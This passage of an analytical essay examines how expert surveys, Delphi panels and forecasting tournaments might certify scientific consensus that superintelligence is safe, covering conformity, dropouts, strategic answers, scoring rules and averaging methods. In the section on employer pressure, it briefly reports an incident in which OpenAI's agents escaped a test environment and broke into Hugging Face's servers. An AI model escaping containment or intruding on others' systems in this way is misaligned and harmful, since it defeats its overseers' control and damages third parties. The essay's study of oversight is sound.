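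The two reviews can be reconciled because accuracy and the cause of agreement are separate matters. A panel's median could improve a little because a few people learned something, while most of the narrowing came from people drifting towards the middle. That drift is mostly harmless for someone who only wants a better estimate, but it matters much more when an authority counts how many experts accept a claim. Rowe and Wright's evidence also comes largely from questions that researchers could score, and a certifying question can't be scored.

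### What anonymity protects against

The method's defenders contrast it with a meeting, where a famous professor may dominate and junior colleagues may keep quiet. RAND's researchers designed the anonymous questionnaires to prevent this. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments on UCLA students in which, more often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback improved them.

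Sharing reasons also helps panellists who disagree only because they read a definition differently to discover this and correct it, which is one purpose Saeri and colleagues give for using the method. Such a change is an improvement even if the panellist has learned nothing new about AI. A dissenter can also present an argument to the whole panel without competing for a turn to speak.

Anonymity in a Delphi panel hides who holds a view, but panellists can still see how many people hold it, and experiments with false feedback suggest that this is enough to change their answers. In a field as small as AI safety, they may also recognise a well-known colleague from the argument. Organisers could weaken the majority's influence by circulating the reasons before the totals, or by withholding the totals altogether.

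### Agreement through departures

Agreement can also rise because dissenters drop out, without any learning or conformity. Suppose that 70 of 100 panellists accept a certifying question in the first round and 30 reject it. Before the last round, 20 of the dissenters leave because they are tired of defending themselves or think the exercise has been rigged. The remaining 80 vote as before, so agreement is now 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. An authority with an 80% threshold would have rejected the proposition in the first round and certified it in the last.

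The Delphi study of AI risks lost 58 of its 272 panellists before it finished. Nothing suggests they left because they disagreed, and people often drop out of long questionnaires because they are busy. But if a certifying panel lost the same number and 193 of the remaining 214 agreed, the organisers would report 90% agreement. If all 58 who left had disagreed, only 71% of the original panel would have agreed.

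The effect of people leaving between rounds is easier to check than the effect of people refusing to take part, because those who leave have already answered once. Organisers can compare the rounds using only the people who stayed, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with LEAP. In the example above, agreement among those people is 87.5% in both rounds, so the whole rise came from departures. If their agreement had instead risen from 75% to 87.5%, 12.5 points of the overall rise would have come from people changing their answers and five from people leaving.

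### Tests that separate the explanations

To find out why panellists changed their answers, the organisers need a control group that answers again without seeing any feedback. This matters particularly in AI, where a major new model could appear between rounds and change opinions on its own. A better design would randomly divide the panel into three groups: one that sees no feedback, one that sees only the totals and one that sees only the reasons. If agreement rose mainly among those who saw the reasons, learning would be the likelier explanation. If the totals alone had the same effect, the organisers should suspect conformity.

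Like testing several wordings, this requires many specialists. With 100 people in each group and agreement near 80%, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Specialists in a small field also talk to one another, so the group that isn't shown the arguments may hear them anyway.

The organisers should also ask everyone who changes an answer to say why, and have people who don't know the results sort the replies. The sorters would count "I hadn't realised that the inspectors can test the system without warning" as learning, but not "I am deferring to the group". However, many people won't admit to deferring, or won't notice that they are. Lorenz and Fritz examined the written reasons from a human panel on cybersecurity and found that its members moved towards the panel's average without citing it.

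After the last round, the authority could also check for pressure to agree in front of the organisers by holding a ballot that nobody can link to a name. Delphi panellists are usually anonymous to one another but not to the organisers, who have to match each person's answers across rounds. Researchers who depend on the authority for funding might not want its staff to know that they were blocking certification. If 90% agreed in the last round and 78% in the ballot, the earlier figure would include people who were unwilling to dissent where the organisers could see them. The ballot would not detect panellists who had sincerely adopted the majority's view for a bad reason.

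Panelists who learn from each other's arguments can still be wrong. A persuasive but mistaken argument could convince the whole panel, and the members' errors would then be correlated even if each had read it carefully. Where debate does not settle a dispute, the AI study suggests trying adversarial collaboration.

### Panels of language models

A Delphi study takes months and a lot of experts' time, so researchers have started to replace the panellists with language models. In Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels, a single model plays five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. For each expert, the model writes an estimate and a reason. It then summarises the discussion as mediator, and each simulated expert revises its estimate. Researchers can repeat the exercise whenever new evidence arrives.

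Estimates from simulated panels can be quite good. In one comparison, two human panels estimated how much AI would help people develop malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them. The simulations also exposed an ambiguous question about ransom payments, which was meant to cover the amount victims pay when they do pay. Most of the simulated experts started from an average that included victims who pay nothing, and rewording the question removed the problem. An authority could use simulated panels to find such faults in a certifying question before taking up specialists' time.

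Agreement within such a panel means very little, though. In another of the comparisons, feedback removed most of the difference between personas played by the same model, which fell from 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round to 0.5. The same persona played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 after feedback, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona. Lorenz and Fritz recommend the first-round spread and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

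*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports similarly little variation among language models in simulated political debates. The models' contributions averaged 2.94 on a measure of quality, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in Europolis, a citizens' deliberation. But the standard deviation was about 0.13 for the models and 0.43 for the people.

Newer models may well produce better estimates and more varied personas, but a simulated panel still could not supply the consensus among scientists that the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires, because no scientists take part in it. Adding personas would produce more output from the same model but no new opinions. The operator could also switch models or rewrite the personas until the panel agreed. And if the model came from a company that wanted permission to build superintelligence, that company's own product would generate all of the panel's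 answers.

Organisers can use language models in a more limited role and leave the judgments to people. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* proposes that AI help combine the arguments of a small panel of senior experts, who then interpret the result. The AI-written summaries in the 2025 risk study served a similar purpose, and they influenced the discussion. One panellist quoted a sentence from the summary on misaligned AI and argued against it at length. A summary that made one side sound weaker could shift a vote, so in a certifying study both sides should approve the summary before the rest of the panel reads it.

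## Strategic and expressive answers

Surveys, tournaments and panels all depend on experts reporting what they believe. Some experts may instead give a strategic answer, intended to influence the outcome. For example, an expert who believes the risk is 20% might say 60% to keep a prohibition in force. Others may give an expressive answer, which shows allegiance or feeling. A researcher might write 0% out of contempt for the question, and would do so even if nobody counted the replies.

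Strategic and expressive motives can overlap. *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle* (Garrett, Bond and Nisbet, 2025) uses "expressive" for both answers meant to raise a person's standing in their own group and answers meant to sway others. An authority using a survey to certify consensus would still want to separate the two, because a better counting rule can make exaggeration pointless for people trying to change the result but won't affect people who aren't.

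### What changes when the answers count

Current surveys of AI researchers have no binding effect, but a survey used to certify consensus could lift a prohibition. The temptation this would create for each expert to answer strategically depends on how many experts take part.

Suppose certification requires 80% agreement, and each of the other experts independently has a 75% chance of accepting the proposition. On a panel of 20, one person's answer decides the result about 20% of the time. In a survey of 2,000, the chance is about 1 in 50 million, although it rises to about 2% if each of the others has exactly an 80% chance of accepting. Members of the small panel therefore have good reason to consider the consequences of their answers. Most people in the large survey can answer however they like with little chance of changing the result, which makes it easier to give expressive answers.

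In an experiment, Robbett and Matthews paid participants for correct answers to political questions. Some answered alone, while others voted in groups and earned money only if the majority was right. Malka and Adelman's (2022) review *Expressive Survey Responding* reports that the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 5 percentage points among people answering alone and about 13 among voters. An authority that enlarged its survey to weaken strategic motives might therefore get more expressive answers.

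### How the counting rule shapes the incentive

Suppose nine experts sincerely estimate the risk of catastrophe at 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. The table shows what happens when one of them misreports.

| | Mean | Median | Experts at or below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine are sincere | 8.2% | 3% | 6 of 9 |
| The expert at 30% says 100% | 16% | 3% | 6 of 9 |
| An expert at 1% says 0% | 8.1% | 3% | 6 of 9 |
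| The expert at 10% says 5% | 7.7% | 3% | 7 of 9 |

If the authority uses the mean, the most worried expert can nearly double the result by exaggerating, while an optimist can lower it by only a tenth of a point. The mean therefore gives people who want to block certification far more power than people who want to secure it. Neither exaggeration moves the median. This doesn't settle which average best summarises sincere answers.

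If the authority counts the experts at or below 5%, an answer of 100% has no more effect than an answer of 6%. The experts just above the threshold then have the most influence. If certification required seven of the nine, the expert at 10% could secure it by lowering their estimate to 5%, and nobody could prove that the answer was insincere. The expert at 30% could do the same, but would have to tell a much bigger lie for a result they presumably don't want. Companies and campaigners would therefore have good reason to focus their lobbying on experts near the threshold.

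In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified the rules that remove the incentive to misreport when the possible results lie on a line, as percentages do, and each participant reports one favourite result. He assumed single-peaked preferences, which means that participants like a result less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Under these conditions, nobody can gain by misreporting if the rule picks the median.

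Moulin also showed that every other such rule is a variation on the median, provided that it treats participants alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks a result if another would suit someone better and nobody worse. In these variations, the organisers add fixed ballots, fewer than the number of participants, and take the median of all the ballots. For example, a cautious authority could add four ballots of 100% to the nine estimates. The median of the 13 ballots is the seventh-lowest, or 10%. Requiring this median to be 5% or less is the same as requiring at least seven of the nine experts to estimate 5% or less, so a count with a high threshold protects against exaggeration just as the median does.

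However, the theorem is about what participants want the panel's figure to be, not what they believe. An expert who wants the figure to be as close as possible to their own estimate should report that estimate honestly. An expert who wants superintelligence built whatever the risk would prefer a figure of 0%, and loses nothing by reporting 0%. If five of the nine felt that way, the median would be 0% even if all five privately believed 20%. Using the median limits how far a few people can move the figure by exaggerating, but it doesn't prevent a majority from setting the figure by misreporting their beliefs. The theorem also doesn't extend directly to decisions with two dimensions, such as separate estimates for safety and controllability.

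### Evidence from political surveys

Most of the evidence on expressive answers comes from political surveys in the United States, where supporters of the two parties often give different answers to factual questions. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some respondents a reward for correct answers. In one experiment, the average partisan gap was 11.8% of the answer scale without a reward and 5.3% when each correct answer earned an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. Asking people to be accurate, without offering a reward, did not significantly reduce the gap. In another experiment, the gap fell from 14.5% to 5.8% when they paid respondents for correct answers, and to 2.8% when they also paid those who admitted they didn't know.

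These results could mean that partisans knew the truth and had been cheering for their side. But the payments did not make answers more accurate, so many respondents may have been guessing in their party's favour. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) lean towards this second explanation. When they removed features of survey questions that encourage guessing, partisan gaps shrank by roughly 40%.

Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, asked a question that required no knowledge. They showed about half of 1,388 American adults photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017, and asked which photo had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15% of Trump voters chose the other photo, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of people who had not voted. Schaffner and Luks published the study in a journal as *Misinformation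 or Expressive Responding?* (2018). Ross and Levy repeated the experiment in 2023 and found a similar but smaller effect.

The political scientist Adam Berinsky doubts that expressive answers are common. He tried several ways of encouraging Republicans to answer sincerely when asked whether Obama was a Muslim, and Democrats when asked whether federal officials had known in advance about the attacks of 11 September 2001. None made much difference, and he concluded that most people who endorsed these rumours believed them. Malka and Adelman largely agree. They report that when one team paid for correct answers to strongly disputed questions, partisan gaps shrank by only about a third, and that payments did not reduce the gaps on COVID-19 questions at all. They still think it very likely that some of the bias in surveys comes from insincere answers.

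### How far this applies to experts

AI researchers know far more about their subject than most voters know about budget deficits, so they should need to guess less on technical questions. But nobody knows the answer to a certifying question about superintelligence, and experts who are unsure might well lean towards the answer that suits their side. Offering an "I don't know" option could reduce this.

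Experts may answer expressively too. Schaffner and Luks found the behaviour especially common among partisans with more interest in politics, and AI researchers' strong interest in AI may have a similar effect. Some researchers also belong to recognisable camps that either worry about superintelligence or scorn that worry. Schaffner and Luks could detect insincere answers because every respondent could see the right answer in the photographs. Forecasts of AI risk can't be checked that way, so an analyst who reads "90% chance of catastrophe" can't tell whether the expert believes it or is sounding an alarm.

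The American results are therefore a reason for caution, but they don't show how many experts would answer insincerely. Even a modest number could decide whether a survey meets a high threshold. Suppose 95% of a panel privately accept that a system is safe, and half the panel belongs to a camp opposed to building it. If 13% of that half reject the proposition to show loyalty despite privately accepting it, the survey would find 88.5% agreement and miss a 90% threshold.

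Malka and Adelman also argue that partisans often treat factual beliefs as interchangeable ways to defend an allegiance. When Martin Bisgaard showed partisans economic news that was bad for their side, they often accepted it but held their own party's government less responsible for the economy. An expert opposed to superintelligence might similarly accept that a system had passed its tests but object to the inspectors. If the system failed, an expert who favoured building it could accept the result but decide that the test was irrelevant. Such an objection might be correct, but the authority should be more suspicious if an expert replaces each answered objection with another and never changes the verdict.

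### Boycotts and organised participation

Experts can also influence the result by boycotting the survey together. Whether this works depends on how the authority treats missing replies. If it counts only the replies it receives, opponents who boycott raise the reported level of agreement and may bring about the certification they oppose. Dissenters who leave a Delphi panel raise reported agreement in the same way.

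If the authority also requires a 90% response rate, a boycott can have the opposite effect. With 85 supporters, 15 opponents and an 80% threshold, the proposition passes if everyone answers. If all the opponents stay away, it fails because the response rate is only 85%. If the authority announces a clear rule in advance, potential boycotters will at least know what effect their absence will have. A boycott can also be a sincere objection to the question, so the authority should publish the reasons people give for it.

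Organised participation is a bigger danger in an open survey. If 1,500 of 2,000 respondents accept a claim, agreement is 75%. A campaign that brings in 1,000 more supporters raises it to 83%. AI company employees have shown that they can organise on this scale. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI development if necessary.

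The statement is evidence that company employees do not all campaign for speed. But its signatories were publicly agreeing with some of their most senior executives, so it gives little evidence of whether employees would disagree with them. Fixing the sampling frame in advance would keep a campaign from adding respondents. Campaigners could still urge their allies on the list to reply, which would bias the result in the same way as ordinary nonresponse.

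### Pressure from employers

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether an employer is discouraging dissent. In early October 2026 it became public that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in.

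OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a company statement in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also alleges repeated violations that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The NPR article quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

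The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as his job. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter the three published on 8 October, says that the company had given her this access for recruiting, that she had asked IT to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. They also write that the dismissals and how OpenAI handled them have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

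Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide between these accounts, and METR declined to comment to NPR. The claim that other employees are afraid comes from the dismissed researchers, who may have heard it from colleagues but have an interest in the dispute. But the remaining employees' beliefs about the dismissals may matter more for a certifying survey than OpenAI's actual reasons. An employee who thinks colleagues were dismissed for speaking to outsiders might give the answer the company would like, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

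In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published a letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns allows staff to report anonymously through a hotline introduced in April 2024 and recognises their right to make disclosures to government agencies, but it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. An engineer might therefore be free to say in a certifying survey that a system is unsafe but not to describe the unreleased test that showed it. The authority could reduce this problem by obtaining legal protection for confidential evidence that experts submit to it.

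### Paying for honest answers

Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty with scoring rules under which people expect their best score when they report what they believe. A common rule gives a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

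which is lowest when p equals q.

The organisers can apply this rule only once they know the outcome, and nobody would be left to apply it after human extinction. The only possible penalty is therefore p², which applies if humanity survives, so an expert who cares only about the score should report 0% whatever they believe. The organisers could instead score forecasts of smaller events, such as accidents within five years, but good scores on those wouldn't show that the same experts had answered honestly about extinction.

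The money would also be too small to change the answers of experts who are thinking about their careers or humanity's survival. If the largest possible penalty were $1,000, experts who believed 5% and reported 1% would expect to lose only $1.60 ($1,000 × 0.04²) more than if they had reported 5%.

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which needs no outcome. Respondents give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be. Part of the score is

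ln(actual share giving the answer / share the group predicted),

so people earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than predicted. They also earn points for accurate predictions. If 40 of 100 experts answer "unsafe" when everyone had predicted 25, each of the 40 scores ln(40/25), or 0.47. The 60 who answer "safe" score ln(60/75), or −0.22.

The method works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who thinks a system is unsafe will usually expect more people to answer "unsafe" than others do, and so will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec showed that honesty is then the best strategy in a sufficiently large group, if respondents start from the same background assumptions, expect the others to be honest and care only about their scores.

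A certifying survey would probably violate the last two conditions. If 20 of the 60 people who think the system is safe secretly agreed to answer "unsafe", 60 people would give that answer instead of the predicted 25, and each would score 0.88. The conspirators would get both a better score and the result they wanted. The serum might still be useful in a low-stakes rehearsal. A large difference between the rehearsal's results and those of the binding survey would suggest that some people had changed their answers for strategic reasons, though events between the two could also explain it.

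Reciprocal scoring, in which XPT participants earned points by predicting one another's forecasts, can also be used without knowing the outcome. But it encourages participants to seek the truth only if they expect the others to report it. An expert who privately believes 20% but expects colleagues to say 1% for the sake of certification can expect to score higher by predicting 1%. If everyone reasons this way, their predictions will agree and they will score well, even if the predictions don't match their private beliefs.

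### Published reasons and secret ballots

Published reasons are useful partly because readers can judge an argument without knowing its author's motives. If an engineer who owns company shares explains why a monitoring system would catch a deceptive model, other engineers can test the claim. Experts who exaggerate an estimate also have to defend it. But experts writing for an audience have more incentive to perform for their side, and their employers can read the reasons too. A skilled advocate may also defend an insincere answer better than a busy scientist defends an honest one.

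A secret ballot prevents employers and colleagues from punishing experts for their answers, and it gives experts less to gain by displaying loyalty. It doesn't remove expressive motives, since people can enjoy supporting their side in private, as some respondents in the American surveys apparently did. It also makes strategic lying safer, because nobody can compare an expert's vote with the expert's other writing.

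Complete anonymity would prevent an authority from checking its experts' eligibility and financial interests. Publishing results by employer can reveal individual answers in small groups. If the nine members from frontier AI companies on the 2025 Delphi panel had all voted the same way in a secret ballot, a published total for that group would have revealed how each of them voted.

The authority could partly resolve this by copying postal voting, where officials check the voter's identity on an outer envelope, then separate it from the sealed ballot inside. One body would verify each expert's identity and interests, and another would count ballots marked only with a broad category, such as "works for an AI developer". The authority could publish totals for large categories and print unsigned reasons separately. Experts could then vote against their employers' wishes more safely, but if the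 system later caused a disaster, nobody could ask a particular expert to justify calling it safe.

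## How far the estimates spread, and what averages hide

A single headline figure can misrepresent experts even if they all answer honestly. Median answers in published studies of AI risk range from 0.12% to 70%, largely because the studies asked about different events. Groups on the same row of the table answered the same question at the same time, so their answers can be compared directly, which is usually not true of answers on different rows.

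| Study | Outcome | Period | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely bad, e.g. human extinction | No end date | AI authors 5% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | AI authors 5% |
| XPT, 2022 | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
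| XPT, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | AI causes extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | AI with conflicting goals causes a catastrophe, e.g. a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | To 2030 | Panellists about 17% (a mean) |
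| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Attendees 25% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Experts 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

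The most comparable rows are those from the XPT and LEAP on the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. The XPT's experts gave 12% in 2022, and LEAP's gave 2% or 10% in 2026, depending on the pace of progress they were told to assume. This is not good evidence that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's figures depend on those assumptions and the two projects recruited different people. ESPAI's 100-year question and the XPT's extinction question also cover similar periods, but ESPAI's included futures in which people survive and lose power. ESPAI's 5% and the XPT's 3% could therefore come from the same beliefs.

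The Summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. The ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey gives a rough idea of how much that could matter. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

Estimates can depend more on which outcome experts are asked about than on which experts are asked. For 2050, LEAP's experts put the probability of the smaller disaster in the table at 62%, but that of the death of a tenth of humanity at 1% or 5%, depending on the pace of progress. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's estimate of existential catastrophe was more than 150 times the sceptics', but the two groups gave similar estimates for the broader set of harms over a thousand years.

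Even whether disagreement grows or shrinks can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hadshar's summary, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median XPT forecasts for AI-caused extinction by three dates.

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
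| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

Over time, the ratio between the two groups' estimates shrinks, while the difference in percentage points grows. Ratios are useful for comparing beliefs about rare events, but a government deciding how much risk to accept would probably care more about the difference, since risks of one in a million and one in a billion would both fall within almost any limit it might set.

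### Inside the groups

Medians hide far larger differences between individuals. In the XPT, 163 superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of AI extinction by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, answered exactly zero, presumably meaning negligible risk. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

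The AI experts' estimates in the XPT were less scattered, but not by much in practical terms. Apart from two far lower figures, the 29 experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between about 1 in 1,000 and near-certainty. Their median of 3% therefore does not represent a typical view.

ESPAI's respondents also differed widely. For extremely bad outcomes, 42% gave a probability below 5% and 38% gave 10% or more, so the middle half of the answers runs from below 5% to at least 10%. ESPAI probably contains fewer tiny estimates than the XPT partly because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Anyone who wanted to enter one in a million for the worst outcome had to make the other four add up to 99.9999%.

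Even at the Summit, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Attendees shared a concern about the subject but disagreed on whether disaster was fairly unlikely or more likely than not.

A narrow confidence interval can give a false impression of agreement. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% interval of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Another sample of similar forecasters would probably have had a median in that range, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the superforecasters gave answers in it. With thousands of participants, the interval could become very narrow even if individuals disagreed just as much.

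When answers are this scattered, the median can move a good deal depending on who is counted, even if nobody changes their mind. Of the 88 superforecasters, 78 later completed a follow-up survey. Hadshar reports that the median of their original forecasts was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Among the AI experts, counting only the 21 who completed the follow-up lowered the median from 3% to 2%.

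### Where the spread comes from

The difference between superforecasters and AI experts explains little of the variation in the XPT's risk estimates, though it gets most of the attention. On a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten, the two groups' medians for 2100 are 0.9 steps apart, while the 5th and 95th percentiles are 5.6 steps apart. If answers followed a bell curve on that scale, the gap between the groups would account for only about 5% of the total variance. This figure is rough because the real answers have a long tail of very low estimates, but most of the variation is clearly between individuals within the same group.

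Wording cannot explain the spread within the XPT, because everyone answered the same question, though people may have read it differently. It could explain much of the difference between studies. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of rare events, the median for AI extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, which is larger than the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles in the XPT. Without a similar test on experts, wording remains the least certain of these sources of spread.

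Each expert's own uncertainty adds to the spread of possible outcomes. When experts give ranges for a quantity, such as economic growth, an analyst can separate this from disagreement:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts.

Suppose two economists expect growth of 2% and 4%, and each has a standard deviation of one point. Each forecast has a variance of 1, and the variance between their expected values is also 1, so individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for half the total. Murphy and colleagues found roughly this balance in LEAP, but it can vary a lot with the question. Between October 2025 and February 2026, economists and AI experts forecast the US economy under different rates of AI progress. For GDP growth in 2030, individual uncertainty accounted for 84% of the variance and disagreement for 16%. For the share of adults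 working or seeking work in 2050, the figures were 48% and 52%.

The experts disagreed mainly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The difference between rapid and slower AI progress accounted for only about 5% of the variance in their forecasts of growth and 4% in their forecasts of labour-force participation.

The same decomposition is misleading for rare events. If expert i gives an event the probability pᵢ, the expert's own variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the event will either happen or not. With p̄ as the mean of the experts' probabilities, the equation becomes

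p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

If one expert puts the risk of extinction at 0.01% and another puts it at 1%, their disagreement makes up only 0.5% of the total variance. Yet the second estimate is 100 times the first, and the two experts would disagree about whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000. An authority should not treat a small share of variance as evidence that experts agree about extinction.

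A single probability also doesn't show how firmly an expert holds it. Two experts may both say 3%, even if one would consider anything from 2% to 4% reasonable and the other anything from 0.1% to 30%. The second could easily give a different answer next month. To tell them apart, organisers would have to ask for a range or repeat the question.

### Three ways to average five estimates

Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 10.7% and their median is 3%. A third way to combine the estimates is to convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root, and convert the result back into a probability. This method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.5%.

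An authority with no idea which expert is right has a good reason to use the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be the one whose probability is correct, the overall chance of catastrophe is the mean, 10.7%. The mean gives full weight to the expert's estimate of 40%, which matters when the possible harm is enormous. But this also means that one careless or exaggerated high answer can dominate it.

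The median is harder for one person to distort, and it did well on the XPT's near-term questions. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. If the two highest estimates rose to 90%, the median would still be 3%, even though two of the five experts would expect a catastrophe.

If a new test result doubles every expert's odds of catastrophe, the geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so an analyst can update the estimates before or after pooling them and get the same result. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities lacks this property. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny estimates, and a single estimate of zero makes the pooled risk zero. An analyst who applied it to the XPT would first have to decide how to handle the seven estimates of zero.

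Changing one of the five answers shows who has the most influence under each rule.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 10.7% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Highest estimate rises from 40% to 90% | 20.7% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 10.7% | 3% | 0.16% |

If the limit for approval were 1%, the expert who lowered their estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion would secure approval under the geometric rule, even though three of the five experts put the risk at 3% or more. The most worried expert has similar power under the mean, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the answers could decide whether approval was granted.

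No averaging rule can make up for poor forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that no existing pooled forecast of existential risk looks reliable, partly because predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus are less accurate over longer periods.

### Measuring agreement

None of the three averages measures agreement. Five experts who all said 3% would have the same median as the five in the example, whose highest estimate is 4,000 times the lowest.

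The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, works badly for answers as skewed as these. In a discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader asked about the superforecasters' estimates of extinction caused by AI by 2030. Their median was 0.0001%, but the reported standard deviation was 2.6 percentage points, 26,000 times as large. A member of the tournament's team confirmed the figure and said it was a little misleading because the answers were far from a bell curve. If 87 of the 88 superforecasters had said practically zero, one answer of about 25% would have produced that standard deviation.

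The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, is less sensitive to one unusual answer. In the five-expert example, it runs from 0.4% to 10%. But it can hide a substantial minority. If 80 of 100 experts say 0.1% and 20 say 30%, both ends of the interquartile range are 0.1%, and the panel appears to agree. Publishing the 95th percentile as well would reveal the minority.

For a certifying question, the most useful measure is the share of experts who put the risk below a stated limit. In the example, two of the five experts put it below 1%, so 40% agree that the risk is acceptable under that limit, whichever average an analyst prefers. This share can change sharply if many estimates are close to the limit, so organisers should publish it for several limits. In ESPAI, for example, 42% of respondents put the risk below 5% and 62% put it below 10%.

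People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree about what to do. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts in the XPT both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among large-scale risks.

### What "experts agree it is safe" would require

Suppose an authority sets the risk limit at 0.1% and defines broad agreement as 90% of experts. At least 90% of the experts in each relevant group would then have to put the risk below 0.1%, under each fair wording of the question. For most of them, the highest estimate they consider reasonable should also be below the limit. An expert whose best guess is 0.05% but who thinks 5% is quite possible has not firmly judged the system safe.

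The minority's estimates matter too. If 90 of 100 experts say 0.05% and the other ten say 0.2%, "experts agree it is safe" is a fair summary, because even the dissenters see a risk close to the 0.1% limit. If those ten say 40%, the mean is about 4%, or 40 times the limit, and an honest summary would have to mention that one expert in ten considers the system extremely dangerous.

The present data are very far from this. At most 42% of ESPAI's respondents gave less than 0.1% for extremely bad outcomes, because the rest gave 5% or more. About two of the XPT's 29 AI experts clearly gave less than 0.1% for extinction by 2100. In LEAP, at least half of the experts gave 10% or more for a catastrophe by 2100 after rapid progress. All three groups were judging AI in general, not a particular system that had passed tests.

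Even the least worried groups would not meet the standard. Half of the XPT's superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.38% or higher. Hadshar also reports results for the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers, and their median was 0.088%. About half of this group would have been below the limit for extinction, but the authority needs nine in ten to be below it. For the death of a tenth of humanity, their median was 1.82%, about 18 times the limit.
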